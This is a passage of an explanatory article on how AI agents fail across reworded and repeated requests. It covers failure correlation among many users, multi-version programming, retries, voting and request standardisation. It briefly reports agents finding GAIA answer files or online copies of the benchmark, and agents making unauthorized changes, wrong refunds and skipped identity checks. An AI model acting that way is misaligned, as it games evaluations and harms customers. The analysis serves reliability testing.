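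The final version also fixes faults in the GAIA test that could have distorted the pattern of failures. Princeton reports that agents could reach a file containing the correct answer and that many found copies of the benchmark online. If an agent found the answer in some runs but not others, it would have seemed less consistent at the task than it really was. Agents also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the test software lacked a component. Those failures would have recurred under every wording and looked like a weakness in the model.

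Rabanser and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their choice of τ-bench tasks. They left out 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. A wrong answer key makes a task fail however the customer words the request.

### Reworded instructions for agents

For the rewording test, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typos. Prompt robustness is accuracy on these versions divided by accuracy on the originals. On the current dashboard, it ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.95.

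These losses are mostly larger than the losses from paraphrases in Brittlebench, partly because the rewordings include typos and fragments. Some rewordings may also change the task. In one published example, the user asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a reworded version, the user begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris, which is easier because the user has already identified the country and its capital.

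Capping the score at 1 adds a small bias. If rewording has no effect, noise still pushes the ratio below 1 about half the time, but the cap lowers any ratio above 1 to exactly 1. The average capped score therefore makes agents look slightly more sensitive to rewording than they are.

Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading is less likely to compound in τ-bench, where only a few sequences of tool calls make sense. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and each later step builds on what the agent found. If so, results from a support agent with ten tools may be a poor guide to how a research agent with access to the whole web behaves.

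They also report that agents coped well with tool failures but remained sensitive to phrasing, and call this counterintuitive. The tool failures were quite mild, though. The test software injected a fault into 20 percent of calls, but the published pseudocode then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries fail about 10 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a failure reached the agent on only about 2 percent of calls, while the rewordings affected every task.

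### What agreement rates can show

Raj and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini and the open-source agent OpenHands with Kimi K2. The tasks were 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, 500 function-calling requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and 64 data-processing tasks. They ran each prompt three times and calculated how often two runs of a task agreed on pass or fail. Agreement was generally between 0.75 and 0.90 under paraphrases, back-translation and added noise.

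Whether an agreement of 0.85 is high depends on the failure rate. The table uses the earlier formula for agreement, $1 - 2(m - J)$, to show what this figure would mean at three failure rates.

| Failure rate | Agreement if all failures were random | Correlation implied by an agreement of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agreement rates can't separate the effect of wording from chance either. Raj and colleagues assume that the results of repeats and rewordings come from the same distribution, so that rewording has no effect of its own, and then test whether agreement is perfect. A single disagreement is enough to show that it isn't, whether wording or chance caused it, so it is no surprise that most of their results are statistically significant.

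Their method for comparing sequences of actions is closer to a crossed test. It compares runs of the original prompt with one another, runs of the changed prompt with one another, and runs of the original prompt with runs of the changed one. If runs differ more between the two prompts than within each prompt, changing the prompt had an effect. They also ran each prompt three times, so they could make the same comparison for pass and fail.

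Some of the disagreement came from faulty rewordings. In a function-calling example, back-translation turned a request for the color values of "navy, purple and maroon" into one for "navy blue, purple, and burgundy". Maroon and burgundy are different colors, so an agent that looked up burgundy would have followed the reworded request and failed the test. In a software example, random typos garbled the expected output quoted in a bug report, and that output helps define success.

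The largest drops came from changes to the agent's surroundings. In one, the prompt told the agent to look up the software problem in an issue tracker instead of describing it. The success rate of OpenHands fell to 25 percent, with a standard error of 16.5 points, and agreement fell to 0.605. In another, the agent had to write its function calls in the XML format instead of JSON. Its success rate fell to 0.1 percent and agreement to 0.345.

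The second result shows consistent failure, although the low agreement makes it look erratic. If 99.9 percent of the runs with XML failed, those runs agreed with one another almost perfectly. Agreement was low because they were compared with runs in the original format, many of which succeeded. An operator who made this change would see nearly every request fail, however customers worded it.

### When wording changes whether an agent calls its tool

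Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that phrasing can affect an agent by changing whether the model calls its tool at all. In their tests with questions about molecules, the median spread in results was 0.17 when the model had to decide whether to use the tool, but 0.02 when they put the tool's report in the prompt. Most of the variation therefore arose before the model had a report to interpret.

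A support agent could fail in the same way. Suppose one customer writes "Check whether order 5512 can still be refunded", and another writes "I can still get a refund on order 5512, right?" The word "check" suggests looking up the order. The second message asks for confirmation, and the agent may quickly say yes based on its general knowledge of refund policies. If it were given the order record, it might answer both customers correctly.

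A small change in wording can have a large effect if it changes whether the agent calls the tool, because without the tool's output the agent has to guess the facts of the case. A tester can check for this by recording whether each run called the right tool, then rerunning the failed wordings with the tool's output already in the prompt. If the failures disappear, the problem lies in the decision to call the tool or in the details of the call.

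An example from Raj and colleagues shows the opposite risk, an unnecessary tool call. The user asks when the Declaration of Independence was signed, but the only available tool calculates a person's age, so the agent shouldn't call it. OpenHands passed when asked "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" and failed when asked "At what time was the signing of the Declaration of Independence?" The new wording may have prompted a call, but the pair is weak evidence because "at what time" could mean the hour of the day, and a single run of each wording can't rule out chance.

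The XML failure also involved a choice of tool. In the JSON run that Raj and colleagues print, the agent wrote its answer to a file with a simple command. In the XML run, it tried a file editor instead, left out a required parameter, and repeated the mistake more than 15 times until it ran out of time. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to badly formed XML, but in this run the agent never wrote the file.

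### Repeats and rewordings in the same study

A few studies measure the effects of both rewording and repetition with the same model and scale. JudgeSense, the study of grader models, found that rewording lowered agreement more than repetition did. *RoboRMBench* (2026) found a much larger gap in reward models for robots, which score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 across repeats of the same input and 0.52 across paraphrases.

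Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance across paraphrases was about 33 times the variance across repeats. If the scores across paraphrases contain as much random noise as the repeats, about 97 percent of their variance comes from wording. A developer who only repeated the test with the same wording would conclude that these models were very stable.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a small pilot that ran reworded prompts with ten random seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling. The same type of behavior appeared across the rewordings, but at different rates. A failure with this pattern depends partly on the request's meaning and partly on its wording, since it can occur however the request is phrased but is more likely with some phrasings. With only ten seeds, some of the differences in rate may be due to chance.

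The largest gap concerns harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check agents' runs for violations such as unauthorized changes, wrong payments and skipped identity checks. According to Princeton, the best agent committed at least one violation in 1 percent of tasks and the worst in 33 percent. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. The published scores do not show whether the same customer request leads to a wrong refund again when the tester repeats or rewords it, so an operator can't tell from them whether a wrong refund was an isolated accident or an error that would affect many customers.

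### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the effect of wording run from almost nothing to half of the variance or more. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The agent in the first worked case fails on 10 percent of runs, with $J_{same}$ at 0.07 and $J_{para}$ at 0.04. If its benchmark wordings are typical, researchers could describe it in all of these ways:

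| Measure | Result for the same agent |
|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy after rewording | 0 points |
| Agreement between runs of different wordings | 88% |
| Loss of agreement compared with repeated runs | 6 points |
| Share of variance due to wording | 33% |
| Brittleness score with one run per wording | 67% |

The agent looks robust in the top row and brittle in the bottom row. After it fails one user's request, it has a 40 percent chance of failing a second user's, and that is the useful figure for an operator with many users.

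Messing's 2.7 percent for prompts is a share of the variance of a benchmark average, while the figure of about one half from Romanou and colleagues is a share of the variance of single answers. Because the denominators differ, both figures could be true of the same model.

Wording's share of the variance can also grow because the total variance shrinks. Suppose wording contributes 0.02 to the variance of each of two agents, but one fails on 5 percent of its runs and the other on 30 percent. Their total variances are 0.0475 and 0.21, so wording accounts for 42 percent of the first agent's variance and about 10 percent of the second's. The better agent looks more sensitive to wording, even though rewording changes the outcome equally often for both.

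Some of the differences are real. Typos lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by more than eight times as many points as the worst paraphrase did, so an average over many kinds of change depends heavily on which changes researchers include. The kind of outcome also matters. A robot's score can shift slightly with every paraphrase, but a customer's plan either renews or doesn't, and many small changes in how an agent works never affect the final result.

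Models also differ in their sensitivity to prompt changes, and size and age don't fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 8B had almost the same accuracy on the original Brittlebench questions, but quotation marks lowered the accuracy of one by 1.9 points and the other by 16.5. Agents with similar accuracy show a similar spread. Two agents on the current dashboard succeed on 50.3 and 52.8 percent of their runs, but their prompt robustness is 0.96 and 0.76. The agent with the higher robustness is less consistent on repeated runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.55 compared with 0.73. Its robustness score indicates that rewording has little effect on its average accuracy, but chance accounts for more than half of the variance in its results.

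## What each kind of failure means for many users

If a support agent fails 10 percent of the time on average across tasks, and 1,000 customers bring it the same task, the operator should expect about 100 failures, whether they come from the task, the wording or chance. But the agent might fail about 100 customers on every task, or it might fail all 1,000 on a few tasks and none on the rest.

Customers who bring the same task can have different names and account numbers, as long as the correct steps are the same.

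### The spread around 100 failures

Suppose $N$ users bring one task, chosen at random. Score each user's run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, so the number of failures is the sum of the scores. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Each score has variance $m(1-m)$. There are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, and if the correlation between any two users' runs is $r$, each pair has covariance $r\,m(1-m)$. The total is

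$$N m(1-m) + N(N-1)\,r\,m(1-m) = N m(1-m)\left[1 + (N-1)r\right]$$

With 1,000 users and $m = 0.10$, the part before the bracket is 90. If runs are independent, $r$ is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5 failures.

In the first worked case, with $J_{same}$ at 0.07 and $J_{para}$ at 0.04, the correlation between users who choose their own words is 1/3. The variance is 90 × 334 = 30,060, and the standard deviation is 173. If everyone sends the same wording, the correlation is 2/3, the variance is 90 × 667 = 60,030, and the standard deviation is 245.

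The table gives the same calculation for the three imaginary agents. The expected number of failures is 100 in every cell.

| Standard deviation of failures among 1,000 users | Users choose their own words | Users all send one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (failures keyed to meaning) | 300 | 300 |
| Agent B (failures keyed to wording) | 9.5 | 300 |
| Agent C (chance failures) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Agent in the worked case | 173 | 245 |

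Agent C will nearly always fail between 80 and 120 of the 1,000 users. Agent B's failure count is as steady as C's when users phrase the request themselves, but if they all copy the same text, B fails either everyone or no one. Agent A fails either everyone or no one however users word the request.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. At $r$ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 31 failures, more than three times the figure for independent runs. Adding users also does little to reduce the relative spread when failures are correlated. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 users cuts the standard deviation from 9.5 to 3 percent of the expected number if failures are independent, but leaves it at 173 percent if the correlation is 1/3.

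Measured correlations are far above 0.01. On the easiest level of GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-5 with web search failed on 37.7 percent of runs, with a correlation of 0.774 between runs of the same question. If 1,000 users sent one of these questions in the same words, the expected number of failures would be 377, with a standard deviation of 426. If the runs were independent, the standard deviation would be 15. For users who choose their own words, the results of Romanou and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.5 for most of the open-weight models they tested. With that correlation and a 10 percent failure rate, the standard deviation for 1,000 users would be 212.

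These standard deviations describe uncertainty about which task the 1,000 users will bring. Results for a single task don't vary this much from day to day. If the task is known and users choose their own words, the number of failures will be close to $1{,}000 \times q(t)$. For a task with $q(t) = 0.4$, the agent will fail about 400 users in each group of 1,000.

### Why the correlation is not enough

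The correlation between pairs of users determines the standard deviation but not how often most users fail together. The three agents in the table below all have $m$ = 0.10 and $J_{para}$ = 0.04.

The first two are the agent from the worked case and the one compared with it there. For the third, $q(t)$ follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Nearly half of that agent's tasks fail for fewer than 1 percent of users, but a few fail for many more, in rare cases almost 100 percent.

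The last column of the table gives the probability that ten users will all fail when they each put the same randomly chosen task in their own words. This probability is the average of $q(t)^{10}$.

| Distribution of $q(t)$ | Tasks that fail for more than half of users | Chance that ten users all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on 2% of tasks, 0.25 on 32%, 0 on the rest | 2% | 2% |
| 0.4 on a quarter of tasks, 0 on the rest | None | 0.003% |
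| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 5% | 0.3% |

The Beta agent has the most tasks that fail for most users, but only about 0.2 percent of its tasks fail for more than nine users in ten. The agent from the worked case has ten times as many such tasks. An operator can't see any of these differences from $m$ and $J_{para}$.

Given the two rates, at most 16 percent of tasks can fail for half of users or more. This limit comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean. The actual share could be anywhere from 0 to 16 percent, which is too wide a range for an operator deciding whether to let an agent delete accounts.

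A tester should therefore report the distribution of $q(t)$, especially its upper tail. The simplest way is to give the share of tasks that fail for more than half of users and the share that fail for more than nine tenths. Estimating these shares takes more runs per task than estimating $J_{para}$. If the tester runs ten wordings of each task once, a task with $q(t)$ at 0.4 will fail on six or more of the ten runs 17 percent of the time. About 4 percent of the second agent's tasks would then seem to fail for most users, although none do. The figure for the Beta agent would be 5 percent, so the test would barely distinguish the two.

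The tester can fix this with a second round. They try 40 new wordings of every task that failed on at least six runs, and count only the new runs. This reduces the share of the second agent's tasks that wrongly appear to fail for most users from 4 percent to about 0.3 percent. The first round will miss some tasks that fail for just over half of users, but it will almost never miss a task that fails for 90 percent of them.

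### Programs that share their failures

The same problem arises when separate teams write versions of one program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) described it by considering all the programs a population of programmers might write. Their *intensity function* gives the share of these programs that would fail on a given input. Its counterpart for agents is $q(t)$.

Others had proposed a model with a single correlation factor. In *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture all the complexity, because the probability of a shared error probably varies from input to input. They used the whole distribution of intensities instead.

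They explain the idea with two coins. Under one set of conditions, each coin has a 0.4 probability of landing on tails, and under another, 0.6. If someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins, each has a 50 percent chance of tails. The chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins, because both coins are tossed under the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

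Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only if almost every input is equally likely to make a version fail, so a low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any program. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a majority vote among five versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this example it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of programs fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

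Eckhardt and Lee had little data, so they had to invent their distributions. Knight and Leveson supplied some data in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program, which determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones.

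Six of the 27 programs never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the first shared faults Knight and Leveson examined all appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on difficult parts of the problem and common misconceptions rather than unclear instructions. Some supporters of the multi-version method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight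 & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the instructions called for the smallest circle that contains them.

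Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, so using a different language often made no difference. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The vote helped because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so most groups of three contained at least two faultless programs. The experiment covers one small program, with only one version from each combination of agent, model and language, so it doesn't show how much repeated attempts by the same agent would differ.

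### What carries over to copies of one model

The basic result applies to a fleet. If some tasks are harder than others, users fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The experiments also suggest that the hardest parts of a task tend to be hard for many writers, whether students or models.

Other parts of the theory don't fit. A finished program usually gives the same result each time it gets the same input, but a copy of a model can fail on a request and succeed when the customer sends it again. The randomness in the older theory comes from the choice of programmer, but every copy in a fleet has the same weights, so the randomness there comes from the customer's wording and from sampling.

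Failures also have different consequences in the two settings. In a multi-version system, all the programs work on the same input, so if only one of three is wrong, a majority vote corrects the mistake. In a fleet, each run serves a different customer. If one of three runs fails, that customer loses their files even if the other two succeed. The operator therefore has to count every failure, including those that a vote would have corrected in a multi-version system.

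Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently, so one user sending a difficult input doesn't make the next user more likely to send it. Customer requests are more clustered than that. A price rise can bring 1,000 cancellation requests in one morning, many of them copied from the same online post.

### When users share a wording

Suppose a fraction $f$ of users copy one text and everyone else chooses their own words. The copied text is the same for about $f^2$ of all pairs of users, so the average correlation is

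$$r = \rho_{para} + f^2\left(\rho_{same} - \rho_{para}\right)$$

In the worked case, if half of the users copy the same text, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.42 and the standard deviation from 173 to 194. If ten texts each reach a tenth of users, the standard deviation is 182. Shared wording adds most to the risk when a single text dominates. The effect is much larger for agent B, whose standard deviation rises from 9.5 to 150 if half of its users copy one text.

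One wording can account for most requests. A button labelled "Cancel plan" may send the agent the same sentence for every customer, and help pages give people phrases to copy. Scheduled jobs send the same instruction every night, so a failure that depends on the wording will recur until someone edits the instruction or the data changes.

Orchestrating agents, which divide up a job and write instructions for other agents, may also reduce the variety in wording. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models that played customers wrote in a more uniform style than people did. If an orchestrator turns 1,000 differently phrased requests into nearly the same instruction, the agents carrying it out will tend to fail together. A tester can check for this by comparing the orchestrator's instructions with the original requests.

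A company's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its agent, applies to all of its customers. A fault in the prompt recurs however customers phrase their requests, so a test that runs each paraphrase several times will count it as a failure that follows the task rather than the wording. Another company's agent might complete the same tasks with the same model and different instructions. Testing under one company's instructions therefore can't show how common a failure is across all agents that use the model.

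Shared text can be very common in usage logs. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They found 774 templates, defined as 500-character openings that appear in at least 100 conversations. Together, these templates account for 39 percent of the collection. The most common, a set of rules for a chatbot in a gaming group, appears about 200,000 times. Others are instructions to write prompts for an image generator, tidy lists of ingredients or decide whether a text is a job advertisement.

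Researchers who want natural conversations often have to discard much of their data for this reason. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed English conversations whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times. The filter removed 36 percent of an earlier version of WildChat and 76 percent of the conversations added later. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed frequent duplicates and templates from another public collection and kept 295,000 of 777,000 English conversations. One request, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", appeared almost 1,000 times.

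An operator shouldn't apply these percentages to a support agent. Free services attract people who run automated scripts, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat doesn't represent typical use. They contrast it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whose users behaved quite differently. Word-for-word repetition also seems to be much rarer than repeated openings. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that 5.8 percent of 13,197 sampled WildChat prompts were exact duplicates, while a looser method that also detects near-copies flagged 31 percent.

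Templates create a risk that $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ don't measure. The template for tidying ingredients appears in about 17,000 conversations, usually with different ingredients, so many different tasks share most of their text. If a sentence in the template misleads the model, the model can fail on all of them. A tester can check for this by running several templates on the same set of tasks and comparing their average failure rates.

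A *semantic cache* can spread a chance failure to many users. It stores a model's answers and reuses them for similar requests, which avoids running the model again. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop gives refunds after 30 days, and the model gives a wrong answer that it would produce only once in 1,000 runs. If the cache stores that answer, everyone who asks a similar question, even in different words, will get it until the entry expires.

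### How many users bring the same task

The harm from a failure also depends on how many people bring the task. If $n_t$ users bring task $t$ in a month, the expected number of failures on that task is $n_t \times q(t)$. Here are four invented examples:

| Failure | Users per month | Share who see it | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to meaning, rare task | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Keyed to meaning, common task | 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 |
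| Keyed to a phrase that 2% of users choose | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Chance, across all tasks | 500,000 | 0.1% | 500 |

The rare task fails every time but affects only five people, while the chance failure seems negligible on any one run but affects about 100 times as many. If the chance failures are independent, the monthly total will nearly always be between 450 and 550. If each one deletes an account, the operator can expect about 500 deletions every month. To stop them, the operator would have to lower the failure rate on ordinary tasks, because no particular task or phrase causes them.

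For failures keyed to meaning, the monthly total is much less predictable if requests are concentrated on a few tasks. With $n$ requests in total, and assuming that different tasks fail independently, the variance of the total number of failures is

$$m(1-m)\left[n + r\sum_t n_t(n_t - 1)\right]$$

Suppose an agent with a 10 percent failure rate and a correlation of 1/3 gets 100,000 requests. The expected number of failures is 10,000. The standard deviation is 95 if every request is a different task, about 1,700 if 100 tasks get 1,000 requests each, and about 17,000 if every request is the same task.

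Studies of semantic caching give some idea of how concentrated real requests are. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that the most common 10 percent of queries about code and documentation make up 45 percent of traffic. In the production system it describes, a cache could answer 55 percent of code requests, 45 percent of questions about programming interfaces, 12 percent of ordinary chat requests and 6 percent of medical questions. The average across all categories, weighted by traffic, is about 34 percent. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites earlier studies that found about 33 percent of requests were repeated or similar, both in web searches and in conversations with language models.

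Such figures may exaggerate how many people are exposed to the same failure, because one person can account for much of the repetition. *MeanCache* (2024) examined more than 27,000 queries from 20 regular ChatGPT users and found that 31 percent closely resembled an earlier query by the same person. *Local-Splitter* (2026) notes that coding agents also often ask variants of one question, such as "explain this file", within a single session. If the agent fails on each variant, one user sees several failures.

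Similar requests can also be different tasks. *SemanticALLI* (2026) points out that two prompts may differ only in one detail that matters to the business. "Cancel my monthly plan" and "cancel my annual plan" differ by one word, but perhaps only the second customer is due a refund. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026), a cache with a fixed similarity threshold answered 23 percent of real web search queries, but more than 1 percent of all queries got a wrong answer. The paper's own method kept errors below 1 percent but answered only 7 percent of queries.

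Operators need to know how many different people bring the same task on the same day. None of these studies counts this, but operators can find it in their own logs. For each common task, they can take the number of distinct customers on the busiest recorded day and multiply it by $q(t)$. A task that 30 people bring on a normal day and 3,000 bring after a price rise is worth testing at the higher number, especially if the announcement contains a sentence that customers can copy.

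## Choosing a remedy for each kind of failure

The cheapest remedy for a failed run is to run the agent again. How well that works depends on why the first run failed.

### Retrying after a failure

In the first worked case, a retry in the same words fails with probability $J_{same}/m = 0.7$, so it succeeds 30 percent of the time. A retry in new words fails with probability $J_{para}/m = 0.4$, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If every failure were due to chance alone, as with agent C, either kind of retry would succeed 90 percent of the time.

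These ratios predict only the first retry, because later retries depend on the mixture of tasks. The table shows the share of the original failures that would remain for the 100 tasks in the worked case.

| Number of retries | Same wording | A new wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 40% |
| Two | 63% | 25% |
| Three | 61% | 21% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 20% |

Retrying with the same wording soon stops helping, because a bad wording fails every time. Rewording the task solves that problem, but it doesn't help with a task that always fails. The other agent with the same three rates has no tasks that always fail, so three reworded retries would leave only 6 percent of its failures unresolved.

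Retrying requires a check that detects failures. One retry in new words lowers the failure rate from 10 to 4 percent if the check catches every failure, but only to 7 percent if it catches half. The check may also wrongly reject a successful run, and a second run in new words then fails about 7 percent of the time.

A retry also can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting an account. After a partial success, it can repeat a step that already worked. If the agent issued a refund and then crashed, a second run might refund the customer twice.

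### What helped a computer-use agent

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared several remedies on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. They ran each task three times under each condition. In the tables below, the first figure is the percentage of runs that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

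The researchers first tried to remove randomness from three small open models by setting the temperature to zero and using server routines that give the same output whatever the batch size. In another condition, the model also wrote a plan once and followed it in every run.

| Model | Usual settings | Temperature zero | Temperature zero and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9 / 22.2 | 29.3 / 16.6 | 31.3 / 21.9 |
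| OpenCUA | 22.6 / 12.5 | 25.9 / 18.0 | 26.2 / 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3 / 15.2 | 29.0 / 20.5 | 26.4 / 16.9 |

Setting the temperature to zero made Qwen worse but improved OpenCUA and UI-TARS, so an operator can't assume it will help. The fixed plan restored most of what Qwen had lost, made little difference to OpenCUA and erased most of UI-TARS's gain.

Results still varied between runs at temperature zero, presumably because the desktop varied. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, which could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

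The researchers then tested these three stronger models with clearer instructions and with up to five retries after a failure. For each retry, the model received either a message saying only that the attempt had failed or feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
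| GPT-5 | 57.6 / 45.4 | 68.1 / 57.6 | 64.5 / 55.7 | 73.0 / 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 73.1 / 67.3 | 73.2 / 66.8 | 77.4 / 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 55.5 / 38.2 | 62.3 / 49.6 | 72.7 / 63.4 |

Retries without feedback eliminated only 10 to 23 percent of the failures, even with five retries. Fresh starts may work better. In ten separate runs of each task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks, compared with 64.5 percent with retries. Ten runs offer more chances than six attempts, but the retrying agents also seem to have continued from whatever state their failed attempt had left. The benchmark's scoring program detected the failures, and an operator has no such program for real requests.

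GPT-5 wrote the clarified instructions after reading the evaluation script, so they added information about what the script would check and were not paraphrases. One original instruction asked for a spreadsheet entry about the researcher Yann LeCun. The clarified version gave the file's location, the address of the right web page and the order of the columns, and success rose from 0 to 100 percent.

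Some clarifications changed the task to suit the script. A user asked for five addresses in Shenzhen, but the script accepted only three, so the new instruction asked for three. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand because the new versions made the task impossible or too easy.

The feedback used the same hidden information. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off the dimming, but the script checked a different setting, and the simulated user told Claude to change that one. The gains therefore show how much a missing detail can matter, but they probably overstate what an operator could achieve by asking customers to be clearer.

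The last remedy used the clarified instructions and gave the agent advice drawn from its own earlier successes and failures on the same task. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 57.6 to 65.1 percent. Kimi's share rose from 38.2 to 42.4 percent, while Claude's fell from 67.3 to 66.2 percent. This method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded.

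### Voting over repeats and rewordings

An operator who can't detect failures can use a majority vote. The software runs the agent several times on copies of the customer's account, then carries out the action the agent chose in most runs. It uses copies because a single run on the live account could delete something before the results were compared.

A majority vote over repeated runs of one wording can correct a failure if $p(t,w)$ is below one half. A vote over rewordings can correct it if $q(t)$ is below one half, even if the task fails every time under a few wordings. Neither vote helps when a task fails under most wordings, because most of the runs fail.

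For the worked case, the overall failure rates would be as follows, if all failing runs choose the same wrong action:

| Number of votes | Repeats of one wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Nine | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited | 6% | 2% |

The last row is an instance of a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026). As the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of situations where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. On tasks that an agent fails more than half the time, adding votes makes failure more likely, as it does with multi-version programs.

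Repeated runs barely help when a model already answers consistently. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses language models to represent individual voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of people. The worst-group error was about the same with five runs as with one.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of vote directly, using OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Its developers had trained it for these tests on ten instructions, one per task. The robot succeeded in 85.6 percent of trials with the original instruction and 47.6 percent with a paraphrase. At each step of a vote, the robot took the proposed action closest to all the others.

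Voting over four samples from one paraphrase raised success to 58.0 percent. Voting over three different paraphrases gave 53.2 percent, not clearly better than using one paraphrase without a vote. Both results were far below success with the original instruction, because voting can average out random errors but not an error that all the paraphrases share. This is an extreme case, since most language models have seen many phrasings of common requests. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, though success fell by a similar amount on the rest.

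Voting across wordings seems to work better for models that grade text. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gave such models five versions of each grading instruction. On three datasets, the scores from one standard instruction had correlations of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with human scores. Keeping only the scores that a strict majority of the five versions agreed on raised the correlations to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55.

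But that method discards the hard cases. On scales with more than two options, 41 percent of cases never reached a majority. When the researchers used the average score for those cases, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. Most of the gain disappeared on the second dataset and half of it on the third. The researchers also didn't compare five wordings with five repeats of a single wording, and acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from grading five times.

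*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve different prompts for checking proofs with twelve repeats of the best single prompt. The twelve different prompts gave more accurate results, but they targeted different kinds of error, so they differed in more than wording.

When a reliable check is available, using it is better than taking a majority vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a majority vote over many answers always returns the most common one, while a check can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports results for questions that its models had failed at a temperature near zero. Five new attempts at each question included a correct answer for about 33 percent of the questions, but voting selected it for only 23 percent.

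### Rewriting requests into one standard wording

An operator can have software rewrite every request into a standard wording instead of running several wordings. "End my plan" and "please stop charging me" would both reach the agent as "Cancel the customer's subscription at the end of the billing period and keep the account open."

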